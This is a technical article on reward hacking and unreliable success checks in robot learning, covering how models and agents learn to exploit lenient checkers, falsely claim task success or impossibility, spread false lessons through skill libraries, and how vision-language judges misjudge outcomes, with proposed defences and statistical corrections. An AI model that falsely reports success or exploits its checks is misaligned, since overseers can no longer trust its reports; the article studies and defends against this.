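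The penalties only partly solved the problem. In the final run, the model again began to check finished work repeatedly. After about round 340, it still reached the goal in about 65% of test episodes, but the share in which it also declared success fell from about 60% to 44%. Fan and colleagues therefore released the version from round 300. They attribute the drift partly to the critic, a second network that estimates the chance of success from simulator state and supplies much of the training signal. Once the task is solved, this estimate stays near 1 whether or not the model stops, so the critic gives the model no reason to call "finish".

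In 240 test episodes, the model made 17 false claims of success before reinforcement learning and 5 afterwards. It also failed less often (63 times instead of 107), but its false-claim rate, the share of failed episodes it claimed as successes, still fell from 15.9% to 7.9%. It declared success more often after the training (167 times instead of 142), so the drop didn't come from making fewer claims. Optimising on a verdict can evidently make claims more accurate if the reward penalises false ones.

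The size of that penalty matters. Suppose the model is about to stop and there is a probability p that the task is done. If it calls "finish", its expected reward is p − 0.3(1 − p). If it stops without the call, it can expect 0.25p. Calling is better when

0.75p > 0.3(1 − p), or p > 29%.

So a model that has to stop does best by claiming success even when failure is more likely. To raise the threshold to 90%, the penalty would have to rise from 0.3 to 6.75. This calculation leaves out the small penalties and the option to keep working. These factors may explain why the model makes fewer false claims than the threshold suggests.

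Training can also discourage true claims if the checker is too strict. In one LIBERO task, a 3.5 mm offset in the success condition rejects objects that lie flat in the right place, and every model scored 0 out of 6. A robot that does this task properly and calls "finish" receives a reward of −0.3, the same as for a false claim.

The same success check supplied the reward and produced the test scores, so the scores can't show whether the model learned to exploit the check. Some evidence suggests that it mostly learned real skill. Reinforcement learning raised its score on lifting and stacking cubes from 55 to 75 in CaP-Bench, a benchmark not used in its training.

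### How a false result spreads through a skill library

Suppose a program stops with an object still held above a stand, and the checker accepts it. The agent saves the lesson "send the open command above the target, then stop" and marks it as successful. Later, it follows this lesson when it has to put a cup on a shelf. If the new task uses the same faulty test, the checker accepts this too, and the lesson seems even more reliable. If the new task has a better checker, the agent fails and may look for the fault in its grasp or camera, because its library lists the release as proven.

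Asking a second agent to reproduce the result doesn't help, because the trick works for that agent too. Sun and colleagues documented this with a false claim of impossibility. Under ASPIRE's procedure, a program failed in all 15 test scenes to put a bottle in a basket, and the agent concluded that a narrow, top-heavy bottle couldn't be placed there. The verifier, another copy of the same model, followed the description, also failed, and judged the lesson sound. The agent on the next task in that scene cited the lesson and failed in all 50 test scenes. Yet in another run of the same procedure, a program placed the first bottle in 88% of scenes.

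It isn't clear how common this is. Sun and colleagues audited the reports on 60 tasks and found many false claims of impossibility, but attributed none to inheritance through the library. In three cases, the coordinating agent had closed a task because of its conclusion about a related one. A false success may be harder to find in such an audit, because nobody has a reason to investigate a task that passed.

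Accepted rollouts can also spread errors through training data. Fan and colleagues' model imitated examples that included 267 episodes in which an earlier trained policy had passed the check. Any phantom success among them would have served as a demonstration.

### Limiting what the agent learns about the check

*Skill2Real* divides the work among three language-model agents. The Proposer writes robot programs and sees only the camera images and command results that a physical robot would also have. The Verifier can inspect simulator state to find out why a program failed, but it must phrase its feedback in terms of those images and commands. For example, it could say that the gripper closed before reaching the handle, but it could not give the handle's coordinates. The Governor stores a new skill only if 25 further rollouts, in scenes not used for training, support it.

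The boundary restricts the wording of the feedback more than the information in it. "Aim a little further left" contains no coordinates, but the Verifier may have worked it out from the hidden position of the handle. Verdicts also carry information, since ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities, enough to locate a tolerance quite precisely. The boundary also doesn't protect against a faulty success test, because the Governor relies on the same evaluation of the rollouts. Trials on a physical robot provide an outside check. The stored skills raised average task completion on the robot from 27.5% to 78.75% over four tasks, with 20 trials per task, so they can't have consisted mainly of tricks that only work in simulation.

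*PyRUA-DataFarm* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) prevents the agent from reading the check. The system rebuilds a real task in simulation, where an agent writes a program, called the expert, that performs the task to produce training data. Before this, another agent writes a contract that lists the stages of the task, the conditions for completing them and the forbidden shortcuts, such as teleporting an object or relaxing the success criterion. A separate agent turns the contract into a judge, which stays fixed from then on. The agent that writes the expert receives the judge's verdicts on practice scenes but can't read the judge or run the scenes reserved for the final test. The system itself runs every rollout and records failed attempts, so a reader can find out how many tries came before a success.

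A list of forbidden shortcuts covers only those that somebody thought of. In one of Zhang and colleagues' trials, the review didn't test speed and accepted five episodes of beating a drum, four of which exceeded the robot's joint speed limit of 3 radians per second. In a trial with a different model, a reviewer rejected five drum episodes for this fault, so the outcome depended on what the reviewer checked. The separation between the agents is also incomplete, since reviewers work with the author's file permissions. The system detects changes to reviewed files but doesn't prevent them.

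Reserved scenes expose a program that works only in the practice scenes, for example because it contains memorised positions. But if the judge never tests whether the gripper has let go, the trick passes in the reserved scenes too. The best evidence again comes from the physical robot, where policies trained only on the system's data succeeded in 93 of 100 trials, compared with 84 for policies trained on human demonstrations. Most of the accepted data must therefore show the task done properly, though the comparison doesn't reveal how many shortcuts the hidden judge prevented.

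### Deciding which lessons to store

ASPIRE, as Sun and colleagues describe it, stores a lesson if a verifier can reproduce it. Sun and colleagues also require that the program behind the lesson works. Let s be the share of development scenes in which the checker accepts the program. The two rules are

ASPIRE: store the lesson if the verifier reproduces it,

Skeptic: store the lesson if the verifier reproduces it and s ≥ 8/15.

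A separate program calculates s from the recorded runs. The agents can read the library but not change it. The lesson about the bottle would have failed this test because its program succeeded in 0 of 15 scenes.

On 60 tasks, the stricter rule alone raised the average success rate from 70.1% to 81.3%. Chance may explain part of the gain, since two runs of ASPIRE's original procedure scored 63.6% and 76.6%. The rule barely changed the number of tasks with false claims of impossibility, which was 16 with the rule and averaged 19.5 without it. To reduce that number, Sun and colleagues added a log of what each action had physically done, such as a gripper closing on air. With both changes, the number fell to an average of 8.5 tasks and the success rate rose to 86.9%.

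A threshold of 8 out of 15 admits programs that fail almost half the time. It is also easier to pass than it looks, because the agent developed its program on the same 15 scenes. A program that really works in 30% of scenes has a 5% chance of passing at least 8 of 15. If an agent writes eight such programs and keeps the best, and their results are independent, the chance that it passes is

1 − 0.95⁸ = 34%.

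Testing the chosen program on new scenes would bring this back to 5%. Skill2Real and PyRUA-DataFarm both use separate scenes for this purpose.

Testing in new scenes doesn't help if the checker is wrong, because a reliable trick passes in all of them and the verifier can reproduce it. In one of Sun and colleagues' runs, a program for turning off a stove closed the gripper on the knob without rotating the gripper, and the checker accepted 12 of 15 attempts. The closing fingers may have turned the knob far enough, or the success condition may be too lenient. The log didn't record the knob's angle, so it is unclear which explanation is right. Either way, the program's success rate is well above the threshold.

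The evidence a check uses also matters. *Skill-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) stores skills for agents in text-based household and shopping environments. Each skill has a rubric, a list of conditions that code tests against the record of an episode. The record contains the agent's actions and the environment's responses but not the agent's thoughts, so an agent that writes "next I will wash the cup" and never does so can't pass a condition that requires washing. For a robot, the record would also need measurements of what each command physically did.

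A rubric may be too lenient if it accepts an episode that the environment scores as a failure, and too strict if it rejects a success. In either case, a language model proposes a revision, which the system adopts only if it agrees with past outcomes at least as well as the old version. When Ma and colleagues switched this safeguard off, 9 of 46 revisions made a rubric worse on at least one measure, compared with none of the 10 revisions adopted with it on.

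This procedure treats the environment's verdict as the truth. If the environment accepted an object held in mid-air, a rubric that correctly rejected it would look too strict, and the system would tend to loosen it. Ma and colleagues' system also cannot delete a skill. It can only narrow the conditions for the skill's use, and the agent can use a new skill before that skill has a rubric.

By default, the policy's reward doesn't include the rubrics, so training can't exploit them directly. When Ma and colleagues added them to the reward, task success fell from 95.3% to 93.8%, which is too small a drop to show that the policy exploited the rubrics.

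### Measuring the gap at each checkpoint

All these defences can miss a gap that nobody anticipated. The protocol that Wan and colleagues propose in their survey of methods for judging robot behaviour is to measure how exploitable a checker is at each checkpoint, meaning each saved version of the policy. A simple way to do this is to take new rollouts from checkpoint k and calculate

gap(k) = success rate according to the checker − success rate according to an independent judge.

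The independent judge can be a person or a second checker that uses different measurements, as long as its results aren't used in training. In the invented training example, the gap grows from 1 to 91 points in ten rounds while the checker's own success rate suggests steady progress. For an agent that isn't trained but may retry, the evaluator can compare attempts accepted on the first try with those accepted after ten or fifty tries.

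The evaluator should count phantom successes separately, because lost and gained successes can cancel out in the overall success rate, as they did when Song and colleagues repaired RoboTwin's checkers. A modest sample of accepted rollouts is enough to detect a large problem. If people examine 60 and find no phantom success, the true share is probably below about 5% (3/60, at 95% confidence). A sample this small can't distinguish 1% from 3%, and a camera angle can mislead human judges, as it did the raters of the simulated hand.

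Developers will be tempted to release the checkpoint with the smallest gap. If they do, they will have used the independent judge to choose it, so they will need another set of judged rollouts to estimate its gap.

### Telling reward hacking from an honest mistake

Hacking a check doesn't require intent. A mismatch between the verdict and the outcome counts as hacking if optimisation caused it. The relevant evidence is whether the verdict influenced the behaviour through training, selection or retries; what the agent could learn about the check from its code, simulator state or earlier verdicts; and whether the mismatch grows as optimisation continues. Access to the check makes exploitation easier but isn't essential, since the simulated hand learned from the raters' choices alone.

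In Song and colleagues' audit, some policies passed a bell-pressing task by stopping above the bell. By this test, they were not reward hacking if they had learned only from demonstrations. The same behaviour would suggest reward hacking in a policy that pressed the bell at first and stopped doing so while it trained on the check's verdict.

The missed finishes in CaPtain became more frequent with training even though they lowered the reward from 1 to 0.25, so they are a side effect of a poor training signal. The extra movements are harder to classify. They got around a limit that counted only requests, but they increased most in failed episodes, so they may not have earned any reward.

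When the verdict is hidden from the agent, a false success claim is not by itself evidence of reward hacking. In CodeActionBench and RUIBench, GPT-6 Astra never saw the verdict and couldn't raise its score by claiming success on a failed attempt. Such claims could come from misread images, outdated observations or the lack of a suitable way to report partial success.

Hiding the verdict doesn't rule out reward hacking either, because the model's developers may earlier have rewarded it for reporting finished work in other settings, and the habit may have carried over. Counts from one finished model can't show whether this happened. Someone with access to saved versions from before and after that training could test each on the same finished and unfinished scenes, asking whether the task is done. If the later versions answered "yes" for more of the unfinished scenes but not for more of the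 finished ones, the training would be the likely cause. To confirm that the reward was responsible, the developers would have to repeat the training with a penalty for false claims and see whether the change disappeared.

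## Using simulator state to test judges that see only images and sensors

A physical robot has no simulator state that records where the cup is, so a person or program must judge from camera images and sensor readings whether the task succeeded, and may be wrong. In simulation, an evaluator can give the same kind of judge only the images and sensor readings, then compare its answers with the simulator state. This gives an estimate of the judge's errors before anyone relies on it for a physical robot.

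### Who judges success on a physical robot

In their survey, Wan and colleagues call judges verifiers and sort them into four families by where the judgment comes from. A person can watch the robot put a cup on a shelf. A rule written beforehand can test a sensor reading, such as whether a scale under the shelf registers the cup's weight. A neural network, such as a vision-language model, can evaluate the images. Or the evaluator can use a signal that the robot's policy or world model already computes, such as the policy's uncertainty about its next action.

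The survey compares these four families on two properties. *Availability* covers the resources a verdict requires, how early in the rollout it arrives and how often an evaluator can ask for one. *Credibility* is how much an evaluator can learn about the task from a high score. Credibility falls as availability rises. Reading the policy's uncertainty takes almost no effort, but a policy can be confident while it repeats a familiar mistake. A person's verdict comes closest to what the instruction meant, but it takes time, and people don't always agree. Li and colleagues cite a study in which three users passed 80%, 63% and 41% of 30 generated simulation tasks.

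### Measuring a judge's errors in simulation

The evaluator records simulated rollouts and saves the camera images alongside the checker's verdicts. The judge receives the images and the instruction. Two rates then describe its errors:

TPR = P(judge accepts | task succeeded),

TNR = P(judge rejects | task failed).

These are the true-positive rate (TPR) and true-negative rate (TNR). For checkers, 1 − TPR is called the silent-failure rate and 1 − TNR is called the phantom-success rate. Bedi used this design to compare image detectors with joint-reading detectors.

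The checker needs an audit first, because its mistakes would count against the judge in the comparison. The judge also shouldn't see the agent's success claim. Li and colleagues describe an experiment with clips of a robot losing progress. Adding one log line that claimed progress turned correct verdicts into wrong ones 10 to 35 percentage points more often than adding a neutral line.

A simulator also lets the evaluator change one thing at a time. They can lower a cup towards the shelf in steps of a few millimetres, render each position from the robot's cameras, and find the height at which the judge starts to accept the placement. If the judge accepts a cup 2 cm in the air from one camera but rejects it from another, the first view is probably inadequate. Fly-by-Code, a system in Li and colleagues' survey, gives an agent similar control. When the agent can't tell whether an attempt succeeded,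 it writes a program that moves the simulated camera or probes the object. False claims of completion fell from 25 to 5 in 60 trials.

Plain accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, can make a useless judge look good. RoboFAC-7B, a model trained to detect robot failures, had a published accuracy of 80.6% on a test set in which 79.7% of the rollouts were failures. On a balanced sample, it rejected all 30 failures but also 28 of the 30 successes. A program that always answered "failure" would have done almost as well on the original test. Studies such as *Foresight* (2026) therefore report balanced accuracy:

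balanced accuracy = (TPR + TNR) / 2.

For RoboFAC-7B on the balanced sample, this is (2/30 + 30/30) / 2 = 0.53, where guessing would score 0.50.

### How well vision-language models judge robots

The RoboFAC check comes from *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026), a benchmark of 2,197 recorded manipulation attempts. Most earlier failure-detection benchmarks each came from a single collection effort, so a good score might not carry over to another robot or camera. FailBench combines 14 public sources, 12 with physical robots and two from simulation. The researchers chose them from about 30 candidates, requiring each to have outcome labels and add a new kind of task, robot or failure.

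The sample contains 1,176 failures and 1,021 successes. Three quarters of the failures happened during ordinary attempts, and most of the others come from staged mistakes or altered recordings. The labels for the simulated attempts come from the simulators' success checks. The researchers also inspected about a quarter of the benchmark by hand and replaced samples whose labels were wrong or ambiguous.

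Each of the 13 tested detectors received the instruction and a visual record of the attempt and had to decide whether it succeeded. The table gives average balanced accuracy for six of them.

| Detector | Kind of model | Physical robots | Simulation | All sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | General-purpose | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-4-31B | General-purpose | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
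| Qwen3-VL-8B | General-purpose | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Guardian | Trained on robot failures | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| RoboReward-8B | Trained on robot failures | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| RoboFAC-7B | Trained on robot failures | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Even the best detector gets about one in four judgments wrong when successes and failures are equally common. Newer models may do better. GPT-6 Astra caught most false claims in RUIBench and accepted nearly all true ones, but Bai and colleagues had first removed tasks on which it rejected many true completions.

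The detectors do well when seeing which object moved is enough to judge success, but poorly when success depends on contact. On a set of assembly tasks, such as fitting parts into a board, no detector scored above 0.60. In one failed attempt, the gripper never closed on some grapes. In one camera view the grapes appeared to be between its fingers, but the other two views showed them on the table. Gemma answered "success" even though it received all three views.

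Navasardyan and colleagues informally read a small share of the errors, mostly Gemma's, and found that the model often noticed an ambiguity and then resolved it in favour of success. Gemma's reasoning was longer on average for wrong answers (1,868 characters) than for correct ones (1,464), so more reasoning doesn't seem to be the remedy.

Cropping the image helped somewhat. In a separate test, Gemini first marked the region that would show whether the attempt had succeeded, then judged the attempt from that region alone. This corrected 223 wrong verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong, raising balanced accuracy from 0.773 to 0.797. On the assembly tasks, balanced accuracy rose only from 0.57 to 0.59, so cropping doesn't make contact much easier to see.

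### Whether training on failures helps

All five of FailBench's specialised detectors scored lower than the general models they were trained from, although two of the differences were negligible. Guardian beat its base model on the two sources its developers had released, but on the other eleven it averaged 0.60 and the base model averaged 0.64.

In the household study described earlier, Singhi and colleagues found that training the judge on failures did help. On LangR, a set of simulated household tasks, an off-the-shelf judge gave no gain, while a trained one raised success from 65% to 71%. On a second set, EB-ALFRED, the agent completed 44% of the tasks with or without the off-the-shelf judge and 49% with the trained one. At each step the agent proposes 16 candidate actions, the judge assesses each five times, and the agent carries out the action with the largest share of "yes" answers.

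To train the judge, the researchers had OpenAI's o3 model write a failed version of each successful demonstration, where the agent might fetch the wrong object, put it in the wrong place, or try to turn on a microwave without first doing the required steps. o3 also generated explanations of why each action was right or wrong. The trained judge also raised the EB-ALFRED score of a much larger policy, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, from 30% to 38%, although it hadn't been trained with that policy. Although the original agent improved overall, its success rate on EB-ALFRED tasks that describe objects by their appearance fell from 48% to 41%.

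The two studies probably differ because of where they tested the judges. Singhi and colleagues used new rooms and instructions, but stayed within the simulators that had supplied the training examples. FailBench tested its detectors on unfamiliar robots, cameras and tasks. RoboJev-27B, another judge in Li and colleagues' survey, had a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on new episodes from an environment it had trained in. But on episodes from other laboratories and robots, it separated successes from failures slightly less well than the same model without the training.

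Singhi and colleagues' result is also weak evidence of whether a model can see that a cup rests on a shelf. Their judge assesses proposed actions, not finished outcomes, and gets much of its information from the policy's written reasoning. A version that received no images did equally well in LangR and nearly as well in EB-ALFRED (47.5%).

### From the judge's verdicts to the true success rate

Suppose a policy has a true success rate p. A judge with known error rates will report

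p_obs = p × TPR + (1 − p)(1 − TNR).

The first term counts the successes it accepts, and the second the failures it accepts by mistake. FailBench's best balanced accuracy doesn't specify the two rates, but assume for illustration that both are 0.77. A true success rate of 30% then reads as

0.30 × 0.77 + 0.70 × 0.23 = 39%,

and a true 90% reads as

0.90 × 0.77 + 0.10 × 0.23 = 72%.

The judge makes the weak policy look better and the strong one look worse, so a gap of 60 points shrinks to 32. Other pairs of error rates with the same balanced accuracy give very different readings:

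| Judge | TPR | TNR | A true 30% reads as | A true 90% reads as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal errors | 77% | 77% | 39% | 72% |
| Lenient | 95% | 59% | 57% | 90% |
| Strict | 59% | 95% | 21% | 54% |

Real judges can be this lopsided. In *OSCAR*, Wu and Gao (2026) tested GPT-5 on 100 human-labelled recordings of physical robots. It accepted 66% of the successes and rejected 90% of the failures, for a balanced accuracy of 0.78. At these rates, a policy that succeeds 90% of the time would appear to succeed only about 60% of the time.

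Solving the formula for p gives the correction:

p = (p_obs + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1).

With both rates at 0.77, a measured rate of 39.2% is corrected to (0.392 − 0.23) / 0.54 = 30%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Dividing by 0.54 also magnifies chance errors. With 100 rollouts and a reading near 50%, the reading has a standard error of 5 points, but the corrected rate has one of about 9. Restoring the original precision would take 3.4 times as many rollouts. Errors in the measured TPR and TNR also affect the corrected rate. If the judge's TNR were really 83%, the corrected rate in the example would be 37% instead of 30%. A TNR of 77% measured on only 50 failures could easily be off by those 6 points.

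Some judges are too inaccurate for their acceptance rates to be corrected. RoboTwin 2.0 includes a vision-language model that judges whether a robot's program worked, and Li and colleagues calculate from its published results that it accepted 61 of 101 failed runs. The published accuracy implies that it also accepted 16 of 29 successful ones. The denominator of the correction is then 0.55 + 0.40 − 1 = −0.05, which means the judge accepted failures about as often as successes. Its acceptance rate on that test therefore gave almost no information about the true success rate.

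### Why one correction may not fit two policies

The correction assumes that the judge makes the same errors on every policy. But some failures are harder to see than others, so its TNR depends on how a policy fails. If a share w_k of the policy's failures are of type k, then

TNR = w₁ × TNR₁ + w₂ × TNR₂ + …

A judge will have a different true negative rate (TNR) on a policy that usually picks up the wrong object than on one that usually stops with the right object just above its target.

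Li and colleagues improved a robot's controller in ManiSkill while keeping the judge, a vision-language model, the same. Adjusting the controller using simulator-confirmed successes raised its success rate from 66.8% to 97.0%. Before the change, the judge accepted 31.1% of the failures in which the object hovered above its target. Afterwards it accepted 50.0% of the remaining hovers, because a larger share were hidden below the rim of a tray. Nobody had optimised the controller against this judge. If developers train a policy on a judge's verdicts, the shift towards failures it accepts could be much larger.

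In an invented comparison with similar error rates, the judge accepts 90% of the successes of both policies, and the evaluator has measured the judge's errors only on policy A.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 60% | 55% |
| Share of failures the judge accepts | 31% | 50% |
| Success rate the judge reports | 66% | 72% |
| Rate after correction with A's error rates | 60% | 69% |

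Policy B is 5 points worse but appears 9 points better after the correction. More rollouts wouldn't help, because the error comes from using the wrong rates. Policies can also differ in TPR, for example if one leaves its arm between the camera and the cup.

Judges also differ in which failures they miss. In FailBench, the general-purpose models mostly detected when a robot had handled the wrong object. But Li and colleagues report that Robometer, a model that scores robot behaviour, rates a success above a failure 81% of the time overall and only 37% of the time when the failure involves the wrong object.

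### What an agreement rate leaves out

Studies often summarise a judge by how often it agrees with human labels. Wan and colleagues point out that this rate doesn't show which side was wrong when the two disagree. The human labeller may have made the mistake, but papers report human error rates far less often than agreement rates. The agreement rate also doesn't show whether the judge's mistakes are false acceptances or false rejections. Li and colleagues report that the evaluator in their robot system Thea, which checks the result after each manipulation, agreed with the true outcome at 93.3% of 90 checkpoints, and that all its errors were false acceptances. An audit of only one kind of verdict is also incomplete. Rui and colleagues checked only their verifier's failure verdicts, so their audit could not detect false acceptances.

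The second is the interval around the rate. For Thea, a standard 95% interval runs from about 86% to 97%. Very small samples can be badly misleading. In SEAR, a benchmark in which coding agents practise simulated robot tasks, an agent calibrated its own success detector on 16 episodes. The detector later marked 699 rollouts as successful, but 91% of those had failed. The low success rate may have contributed. If only 5% of attempts succeed, a detector that accepts every success and half of the failures will be wrong in about 90% of its acceptances.

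The third is the kind of rollout. GE-Sim 2.0 found the same judge eight points less accurate on videos generated by a world model than on recorded ones, and attributes the gap to flaws in the generated videos. GPT-4o's results have also been uneven. WorldGym measured its balanced accuracy at 0.89 on one set of robot recordings and then used it to judge generated rollouts, but in FailBench it averaged 0.69. In *RoboWorld* (2026), GPT-4o and people scored about 100 generated rollouts from 0 to 5. GPT-4o's scores were about one point higher on average, and it sometimes gave a 4 or 5 when the scene had hardly changed.

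Wan and colleagues propose nine measurements for making claims about judges comparable. Six are for judges that select data or rank policies:

- the number of independent rollouts in each condition
- each error rate separately, with the number of labels behind it
- how the rollouts arose: from a person controlling the robot, a script, or the policy under test
- agreement with human labels, together with the agreement between two people
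- how closely the judge's scores match observed success rates
- the change in error on a robot that the judge wasn't trained on

The other three apply when a policy trains against the judge. They are the share of the policy's gain that independent judges confirm, how the judge's error changes during training, and the false acceptances that a deliberate search can find.

### Moving from simulation to the physical robot

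FailBench gives some support for choosing a judge in simulation. The 13 detectors rank almost identically on its simulated and physical sources, with a rank correlation of 0.95. But it has only two simulated sources, and relying on SimplerEnv alone could have misled an evaluator. Qwen3-VL-8B came first there with 0.79, ahead of Gemini's 0.72, but on the physical sources Gemini averaged 0.76 and Qwen 0.68.

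The error rates measured in simulation are less likely to transfer than the ranking. Gemini's balanced accuracy ranged from 0.60 to 0.90 across the physical sources, so its simulated average of 0.77 would be a poor predictor for any one of them. Rendered images may lack the glare and blur of real ones, and a simulator may not reproduce the failures that occur on hardware. Even a change of camera angle can lower accuracy. Li and colleagues cite a test on a physical robot in which a detector built for one gear-insertion task fell to between 51% and 78% balanced accuracy from an unfamiliar angle.

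Simulation can therefore eliminate weak judges and reveal which failures they miss, but an evaluator should measure the final error rates on the physical robot. The simplest method is to have people check a random sample of the rollouts that the judge accepted and another of those it rejected, separately for each policy. Then

p = a × s_A + (1 − a) × s_R,

where a is the share of rollouts that the judge accepted, and s_A and s_R are the shares of the accepted and rejected samples that really succeeded. Suppose the judge accepts 120 of 200 rollouts. People check 40 from each group and find 34 successes among the accepted rollouts and 6 among the rejected ones. The estimate is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 57%, with a standard error of about 4.7 points. Without the judge, 80 labelled rollouts would give about 5.5 points, so the judge saves some labelling but doesn't replace it.

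Wan and colleagues describe SureSim, which applies a similar idea to the simulator itself. It pairs a small number of physical trials with simulated ones and shifts the simulated estimate by the average difference. In either case, the evaluator needs new labels after retraining the policy, because the policy may now fail in different ways. The people who check the sample should also inspect the physical scene where possible, since on video they can miss the same gap under the cup that the judge misses.
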